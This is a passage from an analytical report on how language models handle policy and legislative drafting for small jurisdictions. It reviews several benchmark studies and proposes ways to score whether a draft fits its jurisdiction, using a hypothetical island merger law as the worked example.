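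A recommendation that differs from an expert's is not necessarily worse. Le Coz and colleagues simulated homeless people in Barcelona for three scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the experts had chosen different policies, and the model's policies met the simulated people's needs slightly better. But DeepSeek-R1 had translated each policy into changes in the simulation's numbers, so the result depends partly on one language model's estimates of the policies' effects. The simulation also covers only Barcelona.

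### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

Budgets allow a more concrete comparison because governments publish what they spend. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (April 2026), Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. The prompt gave each country's total, $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany, and listed national challenges such as youth unemployment in Spain and the integration of refugees in Germany. Each model answered six times per country, which produced 48 budgets.

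On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3% of the money in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, compared with a reference figure of 40% to 45%. The highest average was Claude's 25.6% for Spain, while GPT-4o gave about 8% in both countries.

The comparison exaggerates some of the errors because the models had to fund education, justice, the environment and other areas that the reference budget does not list. The reference comes from OECD and European statistics on social spending, and its listed categories add up to about 94% without these areas. Money that a model gave to schools therefore counted as a shortfall somewhere else.

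For a fairer comparison, the next table includes only the five areas with figures on both sides and rescales each side to 100%. It uses the midpoints of the reference ranges and, where the study reports countries separately, the models' figures for Spain.

| Area | Models, as reported | Reference, as reported | Models, rescaled | Reference, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
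| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |

The shortfalls in health and family spending almost disappear. The pension gap shrinks from a factor of nearly three but is still about two, and the excesses in housing and employment grow. A government could not adopt such a budget quickly, because most pension spending goes to benefits that people have already earned.

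Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate more than government accounts, since housing and youth unemployment receive far more public attention than routine pension payments. This is plausible, though both prompts mentioned housing problems and may have caused part of the excess. The researchers did not compare the results with an American budget, so they did not show that the models copied one. Copying is also an unlikely explanation for the pension gap, because the United States spends heavily on pensions through Social Security.

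### Adapting to the country or to the prompt

GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced nearly the same budget for Spain and Germany. Grok allocated 3.4% to migration in Spain and 4.8% in Germany. Claude's budget changed most, putting pensions first in Spain (25.6%, with 22.4% for health) and health first in Germany (25.7%, with 19.7% for pensions). The prompts described each country's problems, so Claude may have relied only on those descriptions and not on its own knowledge of either country.

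Nearly identical budgets for the two countries may also be reasonable. The study used the same reference ranges for both because European welfare states divide their money in broadly similar ways. A stronger test would include a country whose budget should differ, such as a Pacific island state with a young population and few public pensions.

Random variation between answers can also look like adaptation. DeepSeek's health share for Spain ranged from 7% to 24% across six identical requests, and Claude's pension share for Germany ranged from 15% to 26%. An official who asked once about each country could mistake a random difference for a response to local conditions. The study's significance tests do not establish which differences are random, because they seem to treat parts of the same answer as independent observations. With four models and six answers each, the test statistic cannot exceed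 23, yet the study reports 49.5 for justice in Spain. The individual runs still show a clear gap between Claude and GPT-4o on pensions.

A model's country of origin did not predict its budget. The American model Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek were the most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.99 in Spain. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), however, compared models' recommendations on Chinese social security with those of human researchers in ten papers, and found that DeepSeek-R1 took better account of local conditions than GPT-4o. It suggests regional training data as a reason. But DeepSeek-R1 also reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o does not, so the difference may have nothing to do with where the developers are. Both models tended to propose idealised institutions, under what the study calls "frictionless assumptions", without enough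 attention to how a government would put them into practice.

### Reasons for Romanian bills

Romania has about 19 million people, but far less is written about its politics than about American or German politics. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models descriptions of 15 Romanian bills and asked them to write the official memorandum explaining why each bill was needed. Each model wrote five versions for every bill, 450 in all. Another language model compared each version with the real memorandum and scored it from 1 to 5.

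| Model | Overall closeness | Coverage of arguments | Agreement on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

These scores look high partly because the judge never gave less than 3. It also tended to give longer texts higher scores (r = 0.56), and the three best models wrote 5,500 to 8,600 characters per memorandum, while the others wrote about 3,000. The bills and memoranda came from the Romanian parliament's public websites, so some of them could have been in a model's training data.

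The models did best on bills that put EU directives into national law or amended procedures, with an average closeness of 4.53. A proposal to reserve money for a particular religious institution scored 3.93. A directive's purpose is written in its text and 27 countries have to apply it, while the reasons for the religious grant lay in domestic politics. In place of those reasons, the models gave plausible general arguments. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually identified the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with invented article numbers, wrong dates or mismatched institutions.

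Lucau and Voicu attribute the weak results to "contextual ignorance" caused by limited training data. Their experiment cannot confirm this because it has no comparison country. Models might explain an unusual grant in the United States just as poorly. The experiment does suggest that a test made up of routine bills would overstate how well models draft for Malta or Cyprus. Much of those countries' legislation also implements EU directives, so a model could do well on that part and still misinterpret the bills that respond to local circumstances.

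Explaining an existing bill is also easier than recommending one. The models started from the government's decision and only had to supply reasons for it, so the study does not show whether they would have proposed a policy that suited Romania.

### Carrying economic findings from one place to another

No published test appears to compare a model's tax, monetary, trade or competition advice for a large country with its advice for a small one. The closest, *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models detect when an economic finding does not hold elsewhere. It collects 10,490 findings from 2,595 studies in leading economics and finance journals and describes the setting of each finding. Each finding is an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixed result.

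The most relevant part of the study uses 415 pairs of findings on the same or a comparable question. One pair covers the effect of subsidies on insurance take-up in a Chinese province and in an American state programme. For each pair, the model was given the first result and had to predict the second. The two results were the same in about 70% of pairs, so a program that always copied the first would score about 70% but get every pair with different results wrong.

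| Answer from | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy when the two results differed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9% | 47.6% |
| Average of 19 models | 74.8% | 44.3% |
| Always copying the first result | 70.1% | 0% |

When the results differed, the foreign finding made the models' predictions 11.5 points less accurate on average than when they saw only the second setting. This could easily happen when an official in a small ministry attaches an American evaluation of a minimum wage and asks what the policy would do at home. In standard economic theory, a moderate minimum wage can raise employment where one employer dominates the labour market, as may happen on a small island, but reduce it where many employers compete.

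Gemini 3.1 Pro's score shows that this error is not inevitable, and stronger models have appeared since. Human experts make it too. Three economists who answered ten questions of this type got 47.2% of the differing pairs right, against 36.3% for the commercial models on the same questions. This sample is too small to rank people against models. The settings also differ in period and population as well as country, so the results do not measure how well models adapt to a country's size. Models were weakest at predicting that a policy would have no significant effect, with an accuracy of 19%, so someone who relies on them to draft policy could expect results from a policy that has no significant effect.

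The research that models learn from is itself skewed towards one country. *Optimal Inflation Rate* (2026), a review of estimates of the best rate of inflation, found that 85% of the 726 estimates tied to a particular country were for the United States. Those estimates averaged 0.66% a year, while seven estimates for the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Baltic states averaged 2.58%. A model could summarise this literature accurately and still give advice that mostly reflects the American economy. Economists call Sweden a small open economy because it cannot move world prices, but it has its own currency and more than ten million people, so even the Swedish estimates are of little use for Dominica.

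### Advice without a particular country

In *An Agentic AI Assistant for Country-Level Economic Modeling*, Mukashov, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro how various shocks and policy changes would affect Kenya. Three senior economists judged 60.5% of the answers correct enough to use in policymaking, and 38.2% thorough enough about trade-offs. Gemini did best on trade, where textbook rules such as "a weaker currency helps exporters" often apply. It did worse on taxes, where its answers tended to cover what households lost but omit what the government would do with the revenue.

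In one case, cereal farms became 20% less productive, as in a severe drought. Gemini predicted that rural households would suffer most. In a detailed model of the Kenyan economy, however, poor people in cities lost most, because food prices rose and partly compensated rural households, which sell more crops than they buy. The result would change again on an island that imports nearly all its grain, since a poor local harvest would hardly affect prices there. Useful advice depends on who sells food and who buys it, even though "drought hurts farmers" sounds reasonable in either place.

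The evaluation is a limited test of Gemini. Mukashov and colleagues developed a rival system that combines a language model with the economic model, and the economic model's predictions are not observed facts. They also tested only Kenya, so they cannot show that Gemini would have done better on a question about the United States.

An earlier experiment shows that models also apply their own priorities to economic questions. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) had GPT-4o mini rate five kinds of policy for an unnamed "Country X" from 0 to 100, while varying each policy's predicted effects. High unemployment lowered the rating by about 16 points, and greater inequality or environmental harm lowered it by about 14 each. High public debt lowered it by 9 points and high inflation by 7, while faster growth raised it by only 3. Four other models from 2024 and 2025 also gave unemployment the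 most weight when they rated a fiscal stimulus.

These weights depend partly on the size of the changes Chupilkin chose, such as debt at 90% of national output instead of below 60%. Chupilkin named no country, so the experiment does not show whether the weights would change for a particular place. They probably should, because debt of 90% is usually more dangerous for a small island that borrows in foreign currency than for a large country that borrows in its own.

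A model can mention local conditions without changing its advice. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper on household finance, gave leading models the same investment problem for 21 countries, in each country's own language. The explanations referred to local circumstances, but the recommended investments were nearly the same everywhere. Advice varied more between models than between countries. In *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025), a study of advice on computing careers in ten African countries, almost all models recommended cloud services that need robust infrastructure, and models often overlooked national policies. Llama was better at including local companies and government programmes. Neither study tested advice to governments, but both give reviewers a reason to check whether the local details in a draft affect its recommendations.

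### Imported assumptions and generic advice

Advice with imported assumptions relies on conditions in another country, while generic advice takes no account of conditions anywhere in particular. To tell them apart, a study has to measure how well the same advice suits the country whose conditions it might assume. If a model's budget fitted the United States closely and other countries badly, that would suggest imported American assumptions, whereas a budget that fitted every country equally badly would be generic.

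By this standard, the evidence for imported assumptions is weaker in policy advice than in questions about public rules. GPT-4.1's agreement with the South Bend expert fits the expected pattern, but it comes from only a handful of scenarios. Lee and colleagues provide stronger evidence that models apply findings to settings where they do not hold, but the researchers supplied those findings, and many of the pairs may not involve two countries. The nearly uniform investment advice is the clearest case of generic advice. Gemini's answers about Kenya and the memoranda for unusual Romanian bills also look generic, but this is a judgement about their content because there was no comparison country. The Spanish and German budgets were unrealistic in similar ways, but the study does not trace them to a third country.

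For a small government, an imported assumption can produce a precise instruction that nobody can carry out. Generic advice may be correct, but it leaves the official to decide how much to spend, whom to exempt and who will do the work. A large ministry has specialists who can fill in these details, but in a ministry with one policy officer, the officer probably needs help with them.

A foreign agency's name in a model's advice may reveal an imported assumption. Generic advice can contain large-country assumptions without any such marker, for example by recommending a regulator that a small place could not staff.

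## How to measure whether a draft fits its jurisdiction

Listing what a draft assumes about the jurisdiction and checking each assumption is more thorough than searching for the names of foreign agencies, which will miss many large-country assumptions. Checking each assumption takes local knowledge and several hours, which may be why researchers have mostly used quicker methods.

The merger-control law discussed below is a made-up example for an imaginary island with 100,000 people and a GDP of $1.5 billion. Such laws require companies to notify a public authority before they combine, so that the authority can block deals that would harm competition. Four officials regulate the island's electricity and telephone companies, and two judges hear all its major civil cases. Two supermarket chains each sell about 40% of the island's groceries.

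### Listing the premises

Suppose a model's first draft has four main provisions. Companies must notify any merger worth more than $133.9 million. The authority's mergers division decides within 30 days whether to investigate. A competition tribunal hears appeals. The law presumes that a merger is harmful if it gives one company more than 30% of a market.

A premise should be a statement about the island that someone can check. "The island has a competition tribunal" can be checked with a phone call to the court registry, but "the law suits local conditions" is too vague. Some premises are easy to overlook because the draft doesn't state them. The notification clause, for example, makes sense only if the mergers that matter to islanders are worth more than $133.9 million.

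| Premise of the first draft | Holds? | Premise after revision | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mergers are usually worth over $133.9 million | No | Most harmful mergers involve local sales of at least $3 million, and officials can call in the rest | Yes |
| A mergers division has staff to decide within 30 days | No | The utility regulator can decide within 60 days with help from a neighbouring authority | No, until the neighbour agrees |
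| A specialist competition tribunal exists | No | The ordinary court can hear appeals | Yes |
| Most markets have several rivals, so a 30% share is a warning sign | No | Officials can weigh each merger without a market-share rule | Yes |
| The legislature has power over mergers | Yes | Unchanged | Yes |
| A public register identifies company owners | Yes | Unchanged | Yes |
| Courts can order companies to undo a merger | Yes | Unchanged | Yes |
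| Existing law protects confidential documents | Yes | Unchanged | Yes |
| – | – | Companies can work out their sales on the island | Not known |
| – | – | Officials will hear about mergers that nobody notified | Yes |

The revision added two premises, so a reviewer who checked only the original eight would miss them. The new rules also affect one another. Without the 30% presumption, officials must analyse each merger individually, which worsens the staff shortage.

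### The filing threshold

The $133.9 million figure is the current American threshold. The US Federal Trade Commission's notice *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) put it into effect on 17 February 2026. The threshold was originally $50 million, and the commission adjusts it every year for growth in national output.

The threshold equals 8.9% of the island's GDP but about 0.0004% of US GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion. These percentages are only a rough guide to scale, because GDP measures one year's output while a company's price reflects many years of expected profit. If islanders spend $200 million a year on groceries, each of the two large supermarket chains sells about $80 million, and one might buy the other for $40 million. The merged company would have 80% of the market, and the owners would not have to notify anyone.

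The same $133.9 million threshold could also catch deals that hardly affect the island. A $10 billion merger between two multinationals would exceed it even if they sold almost nothing there. Guidance from the International Competition Network (2018), an association of competition authorities, recommends reviewing a merger only if it would have an appreciable local effect, judged by what the companies do in the jurisdiction.

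Scaling the American figure down in proportion to GDP gives about $6,700, which is too low to be a useful merger threshold. Another small place is a better starting point. Jersey has just over 100,000 people, and its economy produced £6.859 billion of value in 2024. Its competition regulator, the JCRA, proposed new thresholds in *Updates to the Competition (Mergers and Acquisitions) (Jersey) Order 2010* (2026). Companies would have to notify a merger if their combined sales in Jersey were at least £5 million and at least two of them each had £2 million.

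Even Jersey's figures need adjusting, because the imaginary island is much poorer. Scaling Jersey's combined sales figure by the size of the economy gives about $1.1 million, while scaling it by population gives nearly $7 million. The revised draft uses $3 million, with at least $1 million from each of two companies. The $3 million figure is a judgement between the two estimates, and officials should test it on real mergers.

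The JCRA tested its proposed merger thresholds on past mergers. Companies had notified 50 between 2020 and 2025, and 37 had complete data. The new thresholds would have captured 12 of those 37. Officials identified five others that they might have wanted to examine, which is one reason the regulator also asked for a power to call in mergers below the thresholds. The incomplete data for the other 13 mergers points to a risk for the revised draft, because its threshold works only if companies can calculate their local sales.

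### The fit score

The simplest summary of the checklist is the share of premises that hold:

Fit score = premises that hold / premises checked

The first draft scores 4/8, or 0.50. The revised draft has ten premises, but nobody has yet checked one of them, that companies can calculate their local sales. Eight of the other nine hold, which gives 0.89. The score will be 0.90 if the unchecked premise is true and 0.80 if it is false. A reviewer should report the number of unchecked premises with the score, because otherwise a draft about a poorly documented place could score well only because few of its premises could be checked.

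The score is easy to inflate. If a reviewer added 12 obviously true premises to the first draft's list, such as "the island has companies", the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.80 without any change to the law. Reviewers therefore need a rule, such as including a premise only if at least one clause would fail without it. Two people should also compile lists separately and compare them.

Another problem is that the score counts every premise equally. If a draft relies on a tribunal that doesn't exist, companies have nowhere to appeal, while an outdated form number causes only minor inconvenience. Reviewers could weight premises by importance, but the weights would be arbitrary. It is probably clearer to report the score together with the failures that would stop the law from working. The first draft has four such failures and the revised draft has one.

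The fit score also favours vague drafts. A law that said only "the government shall prevent harmful mergers" would have few premises and could score 1.0. Reviewers can catch this by listing the decisions that any usable merger law must make, such as who must notify and who hears appeals, and counting how many the draft leaves open.

### What the other methods measure

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Where it misleads |
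|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified-prompt audit | Questions that name no place | How often answers follow each country's rules | Results may not apply once the user names the place |
| Country-swap test | The same request for two or more places | How much the draft changes | Some provisions should stay the same, and answers vary by chance |
| Comparison with experts | Local experts' choices or texts | How often the model agrees with them | Experts disagree, and their own proposals may be poor |
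| Comparison with real budgets or statutes | Official records | How far the draft departs from current practice | Current practice may be what the government wants to change |
| Text overlap with foreign law | A collection of statutes | How much wording the draft shares with each country's law | Useful borrowing looks the same as a mistake |
| Premise checklist | The draft and people who know the place | Which assumptions fail | It depends on which premises the reviewers notice |

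An audit of merger law modelled on Wang and Suresh's or LocQA might ask about "merger notification thresholds" without naming a country, and record which country's figure the model gives. An American figure would show a default, but it wouldn't show what the model would write for an official who names the island. Audits are therefore better for comparing models than for judging a particular document.

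Text overlap is cheap to calculate. For each country, a program can count the draft's eight-word sequences that also appear in that country's statutes:

Overlap = matching sequences / all sequences in the draft

Measuring how much of a draft's wording overlaps with existing laws could help officials find the source of a borrowed clause and look up its court decisions, but it is a poor measure of fit. American law prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and Jersey uses nearly the same test by choice, so a match there doesn't indicate a problem. Copying the American merger filing threshold of $133.9 million into a Jersey draft would do far more damage, yet it would hardly affect the overlap because it is a single number. A model can also paraphrase an American procedure so thoroughly that no sequence of words matches.

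Comparing a draft with an existing statute works only if the statute is good. Jersey's 2010 rules require companies to notify a merger if one of them has at least 40% of any market, even when their businesses are unrelated. Companies in postal services, telecommunications and tobacco importing have regularly had to notify deals for this reason. Jersey's regulator, the JCRA, wants to replace these rules because they catch many mergers that pose no threat to competition. A model that reproduced them exactly would still get a perfect score.

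Budgets have a similar weakness. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán showed that models' social budgets were far from actual spending, but a government that asks for advice may want to spend differently. Official records are most useful for establishing limits, such as how many staff an authority has or how much it can spend.

### The swap score

In a country-swap test of the merger law, a researcher would request one draft for a country of 50 million people and another for the island. Similarity between the drafts is a fault only where people who know both places would advise them differently, so nearly identical drafts would not by themselves prove that the model ignored the island.

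Jersey's proposal contains both kinds of provision. Under its competition law, decision-makers must follow European Union law where possible but may depart from it when local circumstances justify this. The JCRA recommended three exceptions taken from the EU's merger regulation, including one for banks that hold shares temporarily. But it rejected the EU method of assigning a bank's sales to where the bank is based. Jersey has many banks whose customers live elsewhere, so that method would have required notification of mergers with little effect on local competition. A model would be equally wrong to change all of these rules for Jersey or none of them.

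A swap score should therefore measure agreement with experts about what to change:

Swap score = decisions handled as experts would handle them / decisions compared

Suppose a merger law contains ten decisions. Local experts would change six for the island: the threshold, the deadline, the appeal court, the market-share rule, the fee and the power to call in mergers. They would keep the definition of a merger, the legal test, the confidentiality rules and the duty to publish reasons. A model makes acceptable changes to three of the six and keeps three of the other four, so its swap score is 6/10, or 0.60.

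A model that returned the same draft for both places would score 0.40 here, and 0.80 in a field where experts would change only two decisions out of ten. Researchers should therefore report separate results for the decisions experts would change and those they would keep. For the merger law, the model made half the necessary changes and avoided three-quarters of the unnecessary ones.

A change should count only if the result is acceptable. If the model lowered the threshold from $133.9 million to $100 million, it would have adjusted for the island's size, but the supermarket merger would still go unnoticed. A change can also go in the wrong direction. A model might give a small island a shorter deadline because the island has fewer companies to examine. When Jersey's government suggested four weeks for calling in a merger, the JCRA asked for 40 working days, noting that Ireland's better-resourced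 authority has 60.

Models can give quite different answers to the same request, as the repeated budgets for Spain and Germany showed, so a difference between two drafts in any swap test may be due to chance. Researchers should request several drafts for each place and check whether drafts for different places differ more than drafts for the same place.

### Separating writers from scorers

Someone who writes a model answer and marks other answers against it may reward those that resemble their own. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by using two groups of experts. One group wrote or verified a paragraph on each of 30 topics in 15 countries, such as Romania's healthcare system and constitutional reform in Japan. The other read these paragraphs for orientation and scored chatbots' descriptions of the same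 topics.

One study tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025, in English and local languages. Experts rated each description from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone, and the overall score was the average of the four. Grok scored highest at 4.59, followed by Gemini at 4.35 and ChatGPT at 4.10. DeepSeek scored 3.78 and Meta AI 3.63.

Accuracy averaged 4.38 in Brazil and Egypt, and between 3.75 and 3.81 in Mexico, Romania and Colombia. Neutrality and tone were usually good in every country. The experts' notes are more informative than these averages. In Romania, for example, they noted that chatbots described the structure of the hospital system correctly but largely omitted the hospital fires, infection scandals and corruption cases that dominate the domestic debate. A policy draft based on such a description could propose sensible reforms that address the wrong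 problem.

The differences between countries are hard to interpret because the topics also differed. Explaining how Britain funds the National Health Service may be easier than giving a balanced account of the conflict in West Papua. Each country also had different experts, who may have applied different standards. Dragomir and colleagues suggest that chatbots do better on countries with extensive English-language coverage, but the scores don't separate the effect of coverage from those of topic and scorer. Romania is the least populous country in the study.

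Averaging the four scales could hide serious errors in a policy draft. A draft that scored 5 for neutrality, balance and tone but 2 for accuracy would average 4.25, even if it sent appeals to a tribunal that does not exist. Separating writers from scorers is worth copying in tests of drafts, but accuracy needs its own score. Some evaluators also scored the human paragraphs, but the published analysis leaves those scores out, so readers cannot tell whether 4.1 is close to what a person would score.

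### Sources, authority and procedure

A draft may reach the right conclusion for reasons that do not apply in the jurisdiction. For example, a draft of the island's merger law could correctly send appeals to the ordinary court but cite an ordinance that parliament has repealed. A reviewer who checked only the name of the court would approve the clause, and the mistake might go unnoticed until a company challenged it.

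In *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI*, Kuzma proposes evaluating the whole legal argument. The system would produce a structured record of its conclusion, the sources, their order of authority, possible exceptions, the burden of proof, the procedure and the dates when the rules applied. Evaluators would then check each part against the jurisdiction's requirements. Kuzma calls this preserving legal structure and sets out 14 criteria for it.

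The argument can be put in mathematical terms. Scoring only the answer reduces a full record to one component:

(sources, authority, procedure, dates, …, conclusion) → conclusion

Many different records lead to the same conclusion, so no one can tell from a correct conclusion whether the argument was valid. An appeal clause would read "the ordinary court hears appeals" whether it was based on current law or on the repealed ordinance.

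Kuzma also treats "no valid argument exists" as an acceptable output. This is especially useful for small jurisdictions, which may have no rule on a subject. In that case, a model should output that result instead of adapting a foreign rule. Kuzma applied the framework to documented failures of legal AI but did not test experimentally whether reviewers using the 14 criteria catch more errors. Checking every criterion for every clause would take a small ministry a long time, so it might reserve the full procedure for clauses that create offences, fees or rights of appeal.

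The *CrossLex* benchmark uses a simpler version of this idea. Its Grounded Joint score gives a wrong answer zero and multiplies a correct answer by the quality of its citations:

Grounded Joint = average of (1 if the conclusion is correct, otherwise 0) × citation F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of cited sources that are correct and the share of required sources that the model cited. Suppose a clause depends on four acts and the model cites three, of which two are correct. The shares are 2/3 and 2/4, so F1 is 0.57, even if the model's conclusion is right.

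On questions about one named jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached nearly perfect conclusions, but Yang and colleagues gave them combined scores of 59.8% and 46.1%. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 had the best combined score, 66.6%, although its conclusions were slightly less accurate than theirs. Ranking the models by their conclusions alone would have produced a different order. The combined score may be somewhat harsh, since a model loses marks for citing a valid act that is missing from the reference list.

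Giving a model more sources does not remove the need to check them. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) compared legal and medical models and found that verified sources reliably helped the medical models, while the legal models had trouble telling useful citations from misleading ones.

### Language models as judges

Researchers often use a language model to score answers because human scorers are slow and expensive, but the model may share the assumptions it is supposed to detect. A model that treats a competition tribunal as a normal part of any merger law will not flag a draft that sends the island's appeals to one. Wang and Suresh used human annotators because, they argued, an automated judge could reintroduce the bias under study.

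Ceron and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.4 mini, with human labels on 222 pairs of questions and answers. Across all their criteria, 87% of the failures it reported were real (its precision), and it found 75% of the failures that people had identified (its recall). If these rates held for American bias alone, the true failure rate could be estimated as

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

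The reported 9.1% would become about 10.6%. This adjustment is small, but it assumes that the judge misses American assumptions no more often than other faults such as flattery. If the judge shares those assumptions, it will miss more of them, and the true rate will be higher than 10.6%.

The wording of an LLM judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested judges that decide whether AI agents have behaved safely. Some verdicts changed when the researchers reworded the scoring rules, even though human annotators confirmed that the meaning was the same. GPT-5.4 mini was the judge least sensitive to rewording under one set of rules and the most sensitive under another. A judge that proved reliable on tax drafts might therefore be unreliable on merger law.

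To test a judge, a researcher could take a merger law that local lawyers have approved, insert the American threshold in some copies and a nonexistent tribunal in others, and count how many of these errors the judge finds. For ordinary reviews, a model may be more useful for listing a draft's premises than for deciding whether they hold. Even an incomplete list gives local officials something to work from, and they can check the facts themselves.

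### Designing a direct test

*PolicyLLM* (2026) tests how well models understand policy documents from China and the United States. Researchers could test drafting directly by asking models for complete drafts for both small and large jurisdictions and having people who know each place score them.

Each small jurisdiction should have a large partner with a similar legal system, language and income, so that differences in the scores are more likely to reflect size. Jersey could be paired with England, and Malta with Italy. A Caribbean state such as Saint Lucia is harder to match. South Africa has a large population, uses English in government and belongs to the same World Bank income group, but its legal system is quite different. The small jurisdictions should also differ in how much of their law is online. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether a low score came from small size or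 missing documents.

The test should cover several policy fields, including one where copying larger jurisdictions' rules is often sensible. Merger control, disaster relief and public procurement depend heavily on local staff and markets. Data protection could be the comparison, because many governments deliberately follow EU rules. A model that adapted everything would do badly on data protection, even if it did well on merger control.

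Before anyone sees a draft, one group of local experts would write down the relevant facts, such as which courts exist, how many officials are available and which treaties apply. A different group would score the drafts. Researchers would remove authors' names and give every draft the same layout and length limit. They could also ask scorers to guess whether a person or a model wrote each draft, because usually guessing right would mean the scoring was not fully blind.

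Human consultants should write drafts from the same instructions as the models, with a fixed time limit and no AI tools. Without this baseline, a model's low score for a small jurisdiction might only mean that drafting for it is difficult. *Sci2Pol* (2025) compares policy briefs by experts and models. In one example, the small model Qwen3-8B attributed proposals for public ownership and tax changes to a scientific paper that contained neither, while the expert kept to the paper's findings. But consultants also make mistakes, and some would probably copy laws from larger countries.

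The main result would compare the effect of size on models with its effect on consultants:

Excess gap = (model fit in large places − model fit in small places) − (consultant fit in large places − consultant fit in small places)

If models averaged 0.90 in large places and 0.60 in small ones, their gap would be 0.30. If consultants averaged 0.92 and 0.80, their gap would be 0.12. The 0.18 difference between the two gaps would be the part of the models' difficulty with small places that human drafters do not share.

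Three pairs of jurisdictions and four policy fields would give 24 drafting tasks. If three models each wrote three drafts per task and two consultants each wrote one, there would be 264 drafts to score. Reviewing each draft twice, at three hours per review, would take 1,584 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work. The sample would still contain only three small jurisdictions, so an unusual result in one could change the overall conclusion, and adding jurisdictions would help more than adding drafts.

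Finding scorers may be the hardest part. An island of 100,000 people may have only two or three experts in merger law, and they may recognise a consultant's work or have advised on the existing statute. Researchers could recruit retired officials and lawyers from neighbouring islands, but would have to check that these outsiders know the local institutions well enough to notice when a draft gets them wrong.

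## How small governments use models for drafting, and how errors pass review

A small island may have too few experts to score a test of policy drafts, or to write and check its laws. In October 2026, the attorney general of Barbados (population about 280,000), Wilfred Abrahams, told 56 newly admitted lawyers that a lack of drafters had left the government's legislative agenda "completely hamstrung", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Attorney general warns of shortages in criminal law, legislative drafting* (2026). He urged them to consider certification in drafting.

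### The shortage of drafters and policy analysts

Legislative drafters turn policy into legal text, using a ministry's instructions on what it wants to change and why. Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, says bad laws often begin with bad instructions. In the Jamaica Gleaner's *Bad research, bad laws* (2026), she explains that small developing states have recently begun to train policy analysts, but have lacked people to collect data and turn it into proposals, so drafters have to do the ministry's research themselves, partly by looking at what other jurisdictions have done. Some bills reach parliament with no policy to explain why they take the form they do, and courts have objected to laws that infringe on existing ones.

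Foreign rules could therefore enter small states' laws before anyone there used a language model. A model speeds up searching other countries' laws, but it cannot supply facts that the ministry never collected, such as how many firms a licensing scheme would cover.

Daley's association has discussed AI at at least two of its conferences. She told the Jamaica Gleaner that AI is a tool that needs "a skilled artisan", someone who understands the society and economy the law is for, and that drafters must check its output very carefully. If she is right, AI will help experienced drafters most and officials with no drafter to consult least, even though those officials have more reason to use it.

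### Drafting by AI and rules about AI

Plans to regulate AI, such as those announced in Fiji and the Bahamas, are not evidence that a government's officials draft with models. Fiji is preparing an AI policy, a framework for staff skills and a governance framework for its civil service, according to the Free Press Journal's *Fiji Moves To Regulate AI In Public Services*. The Bahamas plans a committee to draft its first AI law, as Bethel (2026) reports in *Innovation Ministry to Establish a National AI Committee*.

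Rules about AI can also contain large-country assumptions. Data protection authorities in small island states have between one and five technical staff, while European ones have hundreds, according to GovInsider's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*. A law that copied European procedures could give such a small office far more work than it can handle.

The best-documented uses of AI in lawmaking are in larger countries, and most of these uses support drafting without replacing it. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes Italian parliamentary staff using AI to group similar amendments and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies using it to classify legislative documents. New Zealand's drafting office came closer to drafting in 2025, when it tested a system that writes first versions of the notes explaining each clause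 of a bill.

Small parliaments are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, two staff members from the British Virgin Islands' House of Assembly attended a workshop on AI in Miami, along with about 30 parliamentary staff from across the Caribbean. One of the two suggested using AI to digitise, organise and search bills and debates, according to BVI Platinum News' *HoA Eyes AI For Parliamentary Modernisation* (2026). Caribbean and British parliamentarians had compared their experiences of using AI in their parliaments at a workshop in Anguilla that June. The British Virgin Islands' deputy speaker came away thinking AI could improve legislative reviews, according to BVI Platinum News' *HoA Joins Regional AI Talks* (2026). Neither article mentions drafting laws with AI.

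Public announcements probably miss much of how small governments use AI. The United Nations Development Programme's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) draws on workshops and meetings in eleven countries and territories, including Trinidad and Tobago. Its central finding is that many of the most consequential decisions about AI happen outside policy frameworks, in procurement offices, vendor contracts and software updates. Civil servants also decide informally how to use AI, without clear guidance, an approval process or anyone accountable for the result. An official who pastes a ministry's request into a chatbot would leave no public record. Workshops can show that officials use AI this way, but not how many do or how often they use it for drafting.

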